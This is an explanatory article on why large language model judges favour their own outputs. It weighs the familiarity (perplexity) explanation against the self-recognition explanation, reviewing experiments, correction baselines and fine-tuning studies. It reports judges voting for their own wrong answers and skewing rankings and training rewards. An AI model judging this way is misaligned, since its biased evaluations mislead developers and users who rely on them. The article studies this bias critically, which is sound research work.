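# Why LLM judges favor their own outputs: the familiarity and self-recognition explanations

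## Self-preference in LLM judges and the two explanations for it

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. Developers use LLM judges to rank models on benchmarks, grade answers that have no single correct form, and produce feedback for training other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the practice, argued that LLM judges are appealing because they scale far better than human raters and can explain each score. The paper also listed ways in which judges might go wrong, such as favoring longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers they generated themselves. It called the last of these "self-enhancement bias", a term from research on social cognition. Most later work calls it self-preference.

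Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. The judge normally sees no author's name, so something in the texts themselves must produce the effect. Two explanations proposed in 2024 have shaped much of the later research. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed the recognition explanation, that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first appeared in 2024) proposed the familiarity explanation, that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and that a judge's own text tends to be predictable to it.

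### How a judge reaches a verdict

Judges mostly work in one of two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. In individual scoring, it reads a single answer and gives it a score or a verdict such as pass or fail. *JudgeStealer* (2026), which calls individual scoring "pointwise", adds a less common format in which the judge ranks a list of answers. Pairwise comparison is the usual way to collect preferences for training, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while individual scoring suits work that needs an absolute grade, such as marking a student's solution against a rubric.

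Panickssery and colleagues used a typical method for turning a judge's verdict into a number. In their pairwise prompt, they gave the model a news article and two unlabeled summaries, asked which summary it preferred, and told it to reply with only "1" or "2". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so an experimenter can read off the probability of each reply. Suppose the judge's own summary comes first, and the judge gives 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "2". Its preference for its own summary is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The experimenter then swaps the two summaries and asks again, because many judges tend to favor one position. If the preference for the same summary is 0.45 in the new order, the score for the pair is the average, 0.60. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

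Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, also ask the judge about each pair twice, but they discard every pair on which its choice changes when the order is swapped. Averaging keeps those pairs and scores them near 0.5. The two procedures can therefore give different measures of self-preference for the same judge, even when its behavior is identical.

For individual scoring, Panickssery and colleagues asked the judge to rate each summary from one to five, then averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 4 gives a score of 3.5. To compare this with the pairwise results, they divided the judge's score for its own summary by the sum of its scores for both summaries, so a 3 for its own and a 2 for the rival's gives 0.6. *SIGMA* (2026), a method for training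 models to follow a written specification, uses a coarser scheme. The judge answers yes or no for each rubric item in a separate call, and the reward is the share of items that pass.

### What self-preference can distort

If a model on a leaderboard is also the judge, self-preference may raise its rank. Panickssery and colleagues point out that another model could gain in the same way merely by being similar to the judge. A skewed ranking matters more in a subject like medicine, where it could steer people toward the worse source of advice. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines self-preference among models that grade answers to medical questions.

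Self-preference is more worrying in training, because the judge's verdicts change the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does the work that human raters would otherwise do. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model either labels which of two answers is better, so that developers can train a separate scoring model on the labels, or assigns rewards directly. Sometimes the judge and the trainee are the same model. In *SIGMA*, for example, the model under training computes both of its own rewards. If such a judge favors answers because they resemble its own, each round of training strengthens the model's existing habits, and it then judges the next round with those stronger habits. Wataoka and colleagues worry in particular about style and policy. A judge could spread its own way of hedging or framing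 a topic to every model that learns from it without any single verdict looking wrong.

Some developers now track self-preference. When Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that generates tests of model behavior, it published benchmarks of 16 frontier models on four behaviors, including "self-preferential bias".

### Preferring without recognizing

Panickssery and colleagues use "prefer" and "recognize" in what they call a prosaic sense. A model shows self-preference if it favors its own outputs over texts by people or other models, and self-recognition if it can tell its own outputs from such texts. Its "own" outputs are those produced by the same underlying model, usually in reply to a quite different prompt. The words suggest an inner life, but neither definition requires the model to have one or to have any notion of itself.

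A model can prefer its own text without recognizing it. The same network generates and judges the text, but in separate conversations, and as the judge it has no record of what it wrote. Experimenters measure self-recognition in another conversation by asking "which summary did you write?" for a pair, or "did you write this?" for a single text. The answers may not match the preferences. A judge might reliably prefer its own summary but do no better than chance at identifying which one it wrote, or it might identify its own work and still grade it fairly. According to the recognition explanation, recognizing its own text leads a judge to prefer it.

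The term "self-preference" also covers cases where a judge rates its own answer higher because that answer is better. A strong model that grades itself against a weak one should prefer itself most of the time. Mahbub and Feng therefore distinguish harmless self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where the rival's answer is better by an independent standard, such as an answer key. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) similarly criticizes early tests for not comparing preferences with the truth, which meant they could mistake an accurate judgment for a biased one.

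Researchers can sometimes detect excess self-preference without knowing which summaries are better. Suppose model A gives its own summaries an average score of 0.6 when comparing them with model B's, and model B does the same for its own. If the two judges agreed about quality, the averages would add up to 1, because a higher score for one model's summaries means a lower score for the other's. They add up to 1.2, so each model prefers its own summaries on at least some of the articles. Panickssery and colleagues use this argument, though it cannot be used to tell which model is wrong, or on which articles.

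### Perplexity

The familiarity explanation rests on a quantity called perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a particular model. For a text of N tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})\right)$$

To calculate perplexity, we average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token just before reading it, flip the sign, and undo the logarithm. Low perplexity means that the model would have guessed most of the text.

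In an invented example, a judge reads two answers to the same question, each four tokens long. It gives the tokens of answer A the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69, which average −0.87. The perplexity is the exponential of the negated average, about 2.38. For answer B, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, the logarithms average −1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the judge was on average as uncertain as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. If both answers are equally good and the familiarity explanation holds, the judge will tend to favor answer A, which has the lower perplexity.

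Perplexity depends on the model and the context, so another judge could find answer B the more predictable of the two. If perplexity were the same for every judge, familiarity could not explain why each judge favors *its own* text.

A model's own text should have low perplexity for it because the model drew the tokens from the same probabilities that enter the perplexity formula. The link is obvious at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. For a model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the link can be stated in terms of surprise, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) note in *From Simulation to Enaction* that when a model reads its own generations, the expected surprise of the next token equals the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how uncertain the model already was. Someone else's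 text has higher expected surprise, by an amount that grows with the distance between that writer's habits and the model's predictions.

A toy example shows the size of this effect. At some point in a sentence, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "a" a probability of 0.2. Its average surprise is 0.50 on text it samples from these probabilities, but 1.33 on text by a writer who chooses "a" 80% of the time and "the" 20% of the time. This single difference in habit raises the model's perplexity from 1.65 to 3.79.

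But bland, conventional prose by another writer can be more predictable to a model than its own text. For example, a third writer who always put "the" here would give the model an average surprise of just 0.22, less than the model's own text does. The model's own answer may also be less predictable to the judge if the judge reads it without the prompt that produced it. Wataoka and colleagues include the user's prompt when they compute perplexity for this kind of comparison.

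Wataoka and colleagues connect low perplexity to familiarity through training. A language model is trained first on huge collections of text and then on example conversations that show it how to behave, and both stages train it to predict that text better. Text that still has high perplexity afterwards is probably unlike the text that was common in training. It may even come from a field in which the model performs poorly, in which case a low score from the model would reflect weak competence as much as preference.

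### The two causal chains

Each explanation can be written as a chain that starts from the fact that the judge generated the text:

- **Familiarity:** the judge generated the text → the text has low perplexity or a familiar style for the judge → the judge rates it highly.
- **Recognition:** the judge generated the text → the judge identifies the text as its own → the judge rates it highly.

Both explanations predict that a judge will favor its own outputs, so a finding of self-preference alone does not support one over the other. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its reply by noting that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, and then gave a list. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave only the list. A human rater preferred the direct reply, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own. The disclaimer may have made the reply more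 familiar, since it is text that GPT-4 would be likely to predict. Or it may have allowed GPT-4 to recognize the reply as its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a model like GPT-4 may reward answers that match the policies it learned in training, which is a kind of familiarity with what an answer does as well as how it is worded.

The two explanations differ on the intermediate steps that lead to self-preference. Under the familiarity explanation, authorship itself has no effect, so a judge should rate another writer's text as highly as its own if the two are equally predictable and equally good. Under the recognition explanation, the judge favors a text because it takes the text for its own work, rightly or wrongly, and predictability by itself has no effect.

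Panickssery and colleagues distinguish two versions of the recognition explanation, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. The first is that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognizes that summary as its own, and the second is that models with a greater ability to recognize themselves show stronger self-preference overall. Their experiments are aimed at the second. For single examples, they suggest rewording texts so that the judge can no longer recognize them, since a judge that cannot tell which answer is its own should have less reason to favor it. Mahbub and Feng took up this idea.

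### When the chains join, and when both are beside the point

The two explanations can also merge. A judge could use low perplexity as the *cue* by which it recognizes itself:

- **Mixed case:** the judge generated the text → the text has low perplexity → the judge identifies the text as its own → the judge rates it highly.

The idea is plausible, since perplexity is a good clue to authorship for anyone who can compute it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses it as the baseline that other methods of self-recognition have to beat. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2024; not Arjun Panickssery of the 2024 paper on judges) note that a model might pass a self-recognition test by relying on how predictable the text is to it, without any knowledge of its own writing style. They call it "true" self-recognition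 only when the model uses such knowledge.

Whether the mixed case supports the recognition explanation is partly a matter of definition. An early version of the paper by Panickssery and colleagues discusses a model that recognizes its own text by its wordiness. Wordiness is then the means of recognition, so the experimenter should not remove it as a rival cause. Perplexity can reasonably be treated the same way if it affects the score only by leading the judge to identify the text as its own. If low perplexity also raises the scores of texts that the judge does not identify as its own, the familiarity explanation is still needed.

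Text quality could confound both explanations. A clear, correct and well-organized answer may have low perplexity because developers train models toward good answers. The judge will also rate it highly, as it should. If asked which of two texts it wrote, the judge may just name the better one. This quality heuristic makes the judge look as if it recognized its own writing whenever its answers happen to be good. Perplexity, claims of authorship and scores would then be correlated across a set of answers, even if none of them affected the others. A correlation between self-recognition and self-preference, or between perplexity and scores, therefore cannot rule out quality as the common cause.

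A model that misread a passage when answering a question is likely to misread it again when judging, and will then prefer its own wrong answer because it matches that misreading. The judge may not have recognized the answer as its own, and might have chosen the same wrong answer in any wording, but to an outside observer this looks like harmful self-preference. Mahbub and Feng treat this agreement with an answer's content as a separate influence, alongside the preference for familiar style.

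### Where the predictions differ

A judge's own text is usually easy for the judge to predict, and the judge usually identifies it as its own. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to separate these three properties. The table lists six ways to try. All six assume that the texts are of equal quality, which is the hardest part to arrange in practice.

| Test | Prediction under the familiarity explanation | Prediction under the recognition explanation |
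|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model's text, with perplexity as low as that of the judge's own | Scores as high as the judge's own text | Scores below the judge's own text, unless the judge mistakes it for its own |
| An unrelated model's text in an unfamiliar style | Scores below the judge's own text, and below familiar text by a stranger | Scores below the judge's own text, but no lower than familiar text by a stranger |
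| The judge's own text, reworded by another model | Score falls, because the wording is less predictable | Score falls, because the judge is less able to identify the text |
| A rival's text, rewritten by the judge | Score rises, and the judge's preference for its own text shrinks | Score rises only if the judge now takes the rival's text for its own |
| A false authorship label on an unchanged text | No change | Score rises if the label credits the judge, and falls if it credits someone else |
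| A judge trained to recognize its own text | No change in self-preference, unless the training also alters which texts the judge finds predictable | Self-preference grows with self-recognition |

Rewording the judge's own text is the most natural experiment, but one of the least informative for telling the two explanations apart. The score should fall under both, and it could also fall because the rewording made the text slightly worse. Having the judge rewrite its rival's answer, called judge paraphrasing, looks more promising because both answers then carry the judge's style. The preference should shrink under the familiarity explanation, but it should also shrink under the recognition explanation if the judge recognizes its own writing by style alone. This is why Mahbub and Feng, who start from the recognition explanation, expected judge paraphrasing to reduce self-preference. The test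 separates the explanations only if researchers also ask the judge which text it wrote.

A false label gives the cleanest contrast because the text and its style stay the same, so any change in the score must come from what the label tells the judge. A label that names a real model also brings in that model's reputation. For this reason, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the work only to the judge itself or to "another language model". The label's position also matters, because perplexity is calculated from probabilities that each depend on everything earlier in the input. A label placed before the text could in principle change how predictable the text is, and placing it after the text avoids this.

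Even a perfect label experiment can show only that a judge raises its score when told that an output is its own. It doesn't test whether the judge can recognize its output from the text alone, as it would have to in ordinary use, where there is no label. Training a judge to recognize its own outputs targets that ability, but it can also change the judge's confidence, its preference for one position, or how predictable it finds a text. The result therefore means little without a comparison group of judges trained on an unrelated task.

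The mixed case does not fit in a single row. A judge that recognizes its own text by low perplexity would also mistake another author's predictable text for its own and favor it, as the familiarity explanation predicts. Matching texts on perplexity therefore cannot distinguish the mixed case from plain familiarity. Labeling the texts by author can, because the judge's belief about who wrote a text affects the score only in the mixed case.

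Both explanations could be partly right. A judge might favor predictable text in general and also favor text it identifies as its own. It would then score its own answers above equally predictable answers from other models, and further above less predictable ones. A false label about who wrote an answer would change the score of any of these answers.

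## How much self-preference remains after controls for quality and judging error

A judge that picks its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons may not be biased. Its answers may be better than the rival's. Even if they aren't, the judge may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, so some of the 70 votes may be guesses that happened to favor its own text. Only the preference that remains after removing the effects of quality and guessing needs to be explained by familiarity or self-recognition. Checking votes against an answer key controls for quality, but a vote for a wrong answer could still be a guess rather than a sign of bias.

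### Questions with checkable answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used three sets of questions with verifiable answers: the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the short Python tasks of MBPP+, which can be checked by running the code. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 series acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B ("1B" means a size of one billion parameters) to GPT-4o. Without a fixed set of rivals, a judge could look more self-preferring just because it faced weaker ones.

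Models that were more accurate on a task also chose their own answers in a larger share of comparisons, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each of the three sets (math, MMLU and code). The better models were also more accurate judges, so this correlation doesn't by itself show that bias grows with capability. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, its vote was right 97.3% of the time on math, 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on code.

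When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still voted for itself 86.2% of the time on math, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on code. More accurate models have fewer wrong answers to favor, but their rate of this harmful self-preference tended to be higher. The trend was weak on code.

The 86.2% average is less reliable than it looks because it gives all seven rival models equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A 72B model seldom misses a math problem that a 1B model gets right, so some of the 100% figures probably rest on only a few questions.

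Chen, Wei and colleagues also let the judges write out their reasoning before voting. On MATH-500, this cut the harmful rate from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.3% to 21.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. Working through the problem again should help a judge that voted for its own wrong answer because it misunderstood the problem, but it is less obvious why this would help a judge that favored the answer for being its own. This hints that ordinary error makes up a good part of the harmful rate.

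### Gold judgments for open-ended questions

Most questions given to LLM judges have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as "gold judgments". Its DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers, minus the share that the gold judgments award to those same answers.

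The reasoning behind the score starts from a standard model of pairwise choice. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and let b be the judge's bias toward its own. The judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). Averaged over all questions x, the difference is

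$$\mathrm{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

If the two answers are equally good (δ = 0) and b = 1, the bias raises the judge's preference for its own answer from 50% to 73%, a DBG score of 23 points. If the judge's answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises the preference only from 95% to 98%. The score therefore understates bias when the two models differ greatly in quality.

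The correction matters even for closely matched models. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%. The gold judges awarded Qwen 54.5%, more than it awarded itself, although the two models' verdicts alone make it look slightly biased. Among Qwen2.5 models compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7% for the 0.5B model but only 2.1% for the 14B model.

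Small scores like the last one are hard to tell from zero. Each win rate comes from 500 questions, so its standard error is about 2.2 points near 50%. The gold judgments are also imperfect. In a check on 100 questions, they agreed with human annotators on 74, although the overall win rates were close (the stronger model won 66% of the time according to the gold judges and 63% according to the annotators).

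The two papers seem to disagree about size. Larger judges have higher harmful rates in one and lower DBG scores in the other. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* contains a formula that explains how both can be true. Let Acc be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, H the probability that it votes for itself when its answer is worse, and L the same probability when its answer is better. Then

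$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{Acc})\,H - \text{Acc}\,(1 - L)$$

The first term is undeserved credit the judge gives itself, and the second is deserved credit it withholds. A strong judge whose answer is better 90% of the time, with H = 0.8 and L = 0.95, has a bias of 0.08 − 0.045, or 3.5 points. A weak judge whose answer is better 20% of the time, and which votes by coin toss, has a bias of 0.4 − 0.1, or 30 points. The strong judge has the higher harmful rate, but the weak judge has the higher overall bias, even though a coin toss involves no preference.

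This could also explain the 0.5B model's high DBG score. A judge that guesses picks its own answer in about half of comparisons. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score will be about 42 points.

### Subtracting the judging error

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Dani Roytburg and colleagues, addresses this problem with a control group. If a judge votes for its own bad answer because the question is too hard for it, it should be about as likely to vote for someone else's bad answer to the same question. The procedure, which the paper calls the Evaluator Quality Baseline, has five steps:

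1. Take a question on which the judge's answer loses to a reference answer from another model or a person, according to an answer key or a gold judge.
2. Ask the judge to compare its own answer with the reference answer, in both orders, and record the average probability of a vote for its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to this question also lose to the reference. Put each of these in place of the judge's answer and repeat the comparison.
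4. Subtract the average probability of a vote for these substitutes from the probability in step 2.
5. Average the differences over all such questions, and test whether the result is above zero.

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.70 and two other wrong answers 0.60 and 0.66. The other two average 0.63, a difference of 0.07. The uncorrected test would show 70% harmful self-preference, but only 7 points of that depend on whose answer the judge was reading.

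The researchers applied the procedure to 37,448 evaluation pairs. They reproduced the experiments of both Chen teams, the news-summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, and Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension test, which includes reworded answers. The table gives some of the results. The "other models" column is the difference between the two columns the paper reports.

| Judge and data | Losing answers by the judge | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for other models' losing answers | Remainder (points) |
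|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 45 | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The 0.5B model gives its own losing answers 49.8% and those of other models 50.0%. Both figures are near chance, so its large DBG score probably reflects guessing.

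Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, votes for its own wrong math answers with an average probability of 54.1%, and 20.0 points of that remain after the subtraction. The 54.1% is lower than the 86.2% from Chen, Wei and colleagues partly because this test averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The 20.0 points come from only 20 questions, but the difference is consistent enough to be statistically significant.

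### How much is left

On MATH-500, the remaining self-preference is zero or negative for seven of the eleven judges and significantly positive for only two, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. On MMLU, it is significantly positive for seven of the eleven. It averages 2.0 points on MATH-500, 4.4 on MBPP+ and 6.9 on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it is between 9 and 12 points for all three judges.

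Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 have a significantly positive remainder, while chance alone would produce about three. Self-preference is therefore real in these experiments, but much less widespread than it appears before correction. The correction also changes which judges show it most. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest uncorrected rates but the largest remainder.

The best-known figure from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is that the baseline removes 89.6% of measured self-preference, leaving about 10%. It is the average of the percentage reductions in the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 54.1 to 20.0 on MATH-500 counts as a 63% reduction. Including the four that do involve news summaries would raise the average to about 93.5%. The conference's lay summary instead describes 89.6% as the share of reported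 instances that lack the signature of true self-preference. That description doesn't fit the paper's tables, in which about half of the combinations keep a significant effect.

I would put less weight on the 10% than on the remainders in points.

The percentage compares a difference with a raw rate, so the 0.5B judge, which chooses at random, counts as having started with 49.8% self-preference and lost all of it, even though it had none at the start. A negative remainder counts as a fall of more than 100%, which raises the average further.

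The baseline also complicates the finding that reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the effect as inconsistent, and on MMLU the uncorrected rate rose for four of the five judges that reasoned before voting. But the self-preference left after the baseline correction fell for all five, from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison is rough because the runs with and without reasoning used different numbers of examples. It is still consistent with the idea that reasoning weakens the part of the preference specific to the judge's own text, even where it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

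### Are the substitute answers a fair comparison?

The subtraction works only if the substitutes are about as bad as the judge's own answer, but the procedure guarantees only that both lose to the same reference. For a math problem this is a reasonable match, since both answers are wrong. But they can be wrong in different ways, and the judge may just be misreading the problem the same way again.

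To check this, the researchers kept only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable datasets, Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges showed no remaining self-preference. Agreement with the final answer therefore cannot fully explain the self-preference of the three large judges. Something in the reasoning or the wording must also matter, and both the familiarity and the self-recognition explanations would place the cause there.

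The match is much looser for news summaries, where a losing summary can be nearly as good as the winner or far worse. This affects the re-test of the 2024 data from Panickssery and colleagues. The judges were again GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 decided which summaries were better. All four remainders were negative, between −17.8 and −22.8 points, meaning the judges gave more support to other models' losing summaries than to their own.

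GPT-4's result may reflect the quality of the substitutes rather than a dislike of its own writing. The substitutes came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models, and may have been better than GPT-4's summaries even when they lost to the reference. Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a judge favoring its own text when people consider the two texts equally good, but the re-test excludes such pairs because it covers only summaries that lost. The re-test therefore neither supports nor refutes the original finding.

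### Uncertain votes

The researchers also measured how uncertain the judges' votes were, using entropy, which for a choice between two answers ranges from 0 bits when the judge is certain to 1 bit when it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. In 41 of 56 experiments, votes were more uncertain on questions where the judge's own answer had lost than on those where it had won. This supports the view that judges often guess on hard questions.

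On the hard questions, a judge's average entropy when it compared its own answer with the reference had a correlation of 0.85 with its average entropy when it compared a substitute with the reference. The paper treats this as further evidence that judging error, rather than a preference for the judge's own text, explains the votes. The entropy results show that the judge is about as confident in both comparisons, but entropy is a poor test of preference because it doesn't show which answer the judge favors. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over the reference with probability 0.8, and a substitute over the reference with probability 0.2, has an entropy of 0.72 bits in both cases, despite a 60-point difference in favor of its own answer.

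### What the subtraction does to familiarity

The baseline can include part of the familiarity effect, but it includes none of the recognition effect. In a hypothetical example where the effects add together, judging error on a hard question adds 30 points to the judge's vote, whichever losing answer the judge reads. The judge's own answer gains another 12 points for its familiar style and 5 because the judge recognizes it, for a total of 47. A substitute written in a fairly similar style gains 9 for familiarity and nothing for recognition, for a total of 39.

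The remaining 8 points include all 5 points from recognition but only 3 of the 12 from familiarity, because the substitute also gained the other 9. If the substitute had been just as familiar to the judge as its own answer, the remainder would have included none of familiarity's effect, even though familiarity would still have raised the judge's vote for both. Real effects may not add up so neatly, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

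A remainder near zero is therefore better evidence against the recognition explanation than against the familiarity explanation, at least if the judge doesn't misidentify the substitutes as its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes much of the observed bias to uncertainty "rather than self-recognition", which is a fair reading where the substitutes are well matched, but this doesn't rule out familiarity. A large remainder, like Qwen2.5-72B's 20 points, could come from recognition or from the extra familiarity of the judge's own text.

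The researchers checked one source of shared familiarity by leaving out substitutes from models in the judge's own family, which might write much like the judge. This raised the average remainder only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. But models from different developers can also write in similar, conventional prose that any of them would predict well. Measuring the judge's perplexity on every losing answer, both its own and the substitutes', would show how much of the familiarity effect the subtraction removes.

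## Training judges to recognize their own text

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned judges (continued their training on a small set of new examples) to change how well they recognized their own text, then checked whether their preferences changed too. This is a more direct test than subtracting a baseline, which can't separate familiarity from recognition. Much of the evidence for the recognition explanation comes from this experiment.

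### The 2024 experiment

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each XSUM article comes with a one-sentence summary by a human writer, and each CNN/DailyMail article comes with three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 (the 7B chat version) summarized the same articles in the same formats. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other two models and the human writers.

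The researchers asked the judge which of two summaries it preferred and, in a separate conversation, which one it had written. They scored both answers from the probabilities of "1" and "2", averaged over the two orders of the summaries. A recognition score of 0.5 means that the judge could not distinguish its own summary from the other.

Before any training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Its self-preference scores were 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance at recognizing their own summaries. GPT-3.5 scored 0.535 and 0.481 on the two datasets, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505. GPT-3.5 preferred other writers' summaries on CNN/DailyMail, with a self-preference score of 0.431.

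Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators to check whether GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was deserved. In 900 comparisons between the models' summaries, the annotators chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 favored itself more than the difference in quality could justify. Comparing GPT-4's scores with the annotators' choices is imprecise, however, because GPT-4's average scores also include its comparisons with human-written summaries, which all three judges favored least.

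The researchers trained the models on half of the articles and kept the other half for testing. Each training example consisted of a pair of summaries, a question about which one the model wrote, and the number of the correct summary as the target. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 this way, but not GPT-4, the only judge that already recognized its own text well. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on both. The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5, including those for control models trained on unrelated tasks.

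| Training of GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Own text, 10 examples from XSUM | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.489 | 0.421 |
| Own text, 500 from XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Own text, 500 from CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Longer summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
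| More vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| More readable summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

GPT-3.5 favored its own summaries more strongly the better it recognized them, including on the dataset it had not trained on. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the recognition and preference scores for every model, the points fell close to a straight line.

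### The Llama 2 figures

According to the 2024 paper's summary of its findings, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both score above 90% on self-recognition after training on 500 examples. This is about right for GPT-3.5, but Llama 2's highest score with that much training is 0.793, on CNN/DailyMail after training on XSUM. When tested on the same dataset it was trained on, Llama 2 scored only 0.454 for XSUM and 0.592 for CNN/DailyMail.

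Some of the Llama 2 scores also conflict with other figures in the paper. If a judge's choice changes when the summaries swap places, its score in one of the two orders is below 0.5, so its average for that pair is below 0.75. The paper reports that Llama 2, after training on CNN/DailyMail to always answer "1", changed its choice this way on 97.6% of CNN/DailyMail pairs. Its recognition score there can't have been much above 0.75, but the paper gives 0.949. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different runs. The evidence for a straight line is therefore much stronger for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2.

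### Correlations within a dataset

The researchers also asked whether a judge more strongly prefers the individual summaries it is more confident it wrote. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares how recognition scores and preference scores rank each pair of articles in a dataset. τ is the share of pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For untrained GPT-3.5 on XSUM, τ was 0.41, which means that the scores ranked about 70% of pairs in the same order and 30% in opposite orders.

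The correlation was positive for every trained model. Panickssery and colleagues write that it did not change meaningfully as recognition improved, but that claim fits Llama 2 better than GPT-3.5. After training on 500 XSUM examples, the correlation (τ) for GPT-3.5 rose from 0.41 to 0.74 on that dataset and from 0.37 to 0.82 on CNN/DailyMail.

Before training, Llama 2 had a τ of 0.73 on XSUM, although it could hardly recognize its own summaries. Recognition therefore can't explain why it favored them. Something else must have moved its answers about authorship and quality together, such as the quality heuristic, in which the judge claims whichever summary it thinks is better. The same thing could produce much of the correlation in the other models.

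### Why the control models fall on the same line

Fine-tuning might raise self-preference for reasons unrelated to recognition. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one by a standard formula. They trained two more to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these models followed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the models trained to recognize their own text, which they take as evidence against a confound in the training procedure.

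The constant and random answers add little to this argument. A judge that always answers "1" scores exactly 0.5 on both questions because the researchers average over the two orders, so its point would fall on any line through the middle of the plot.

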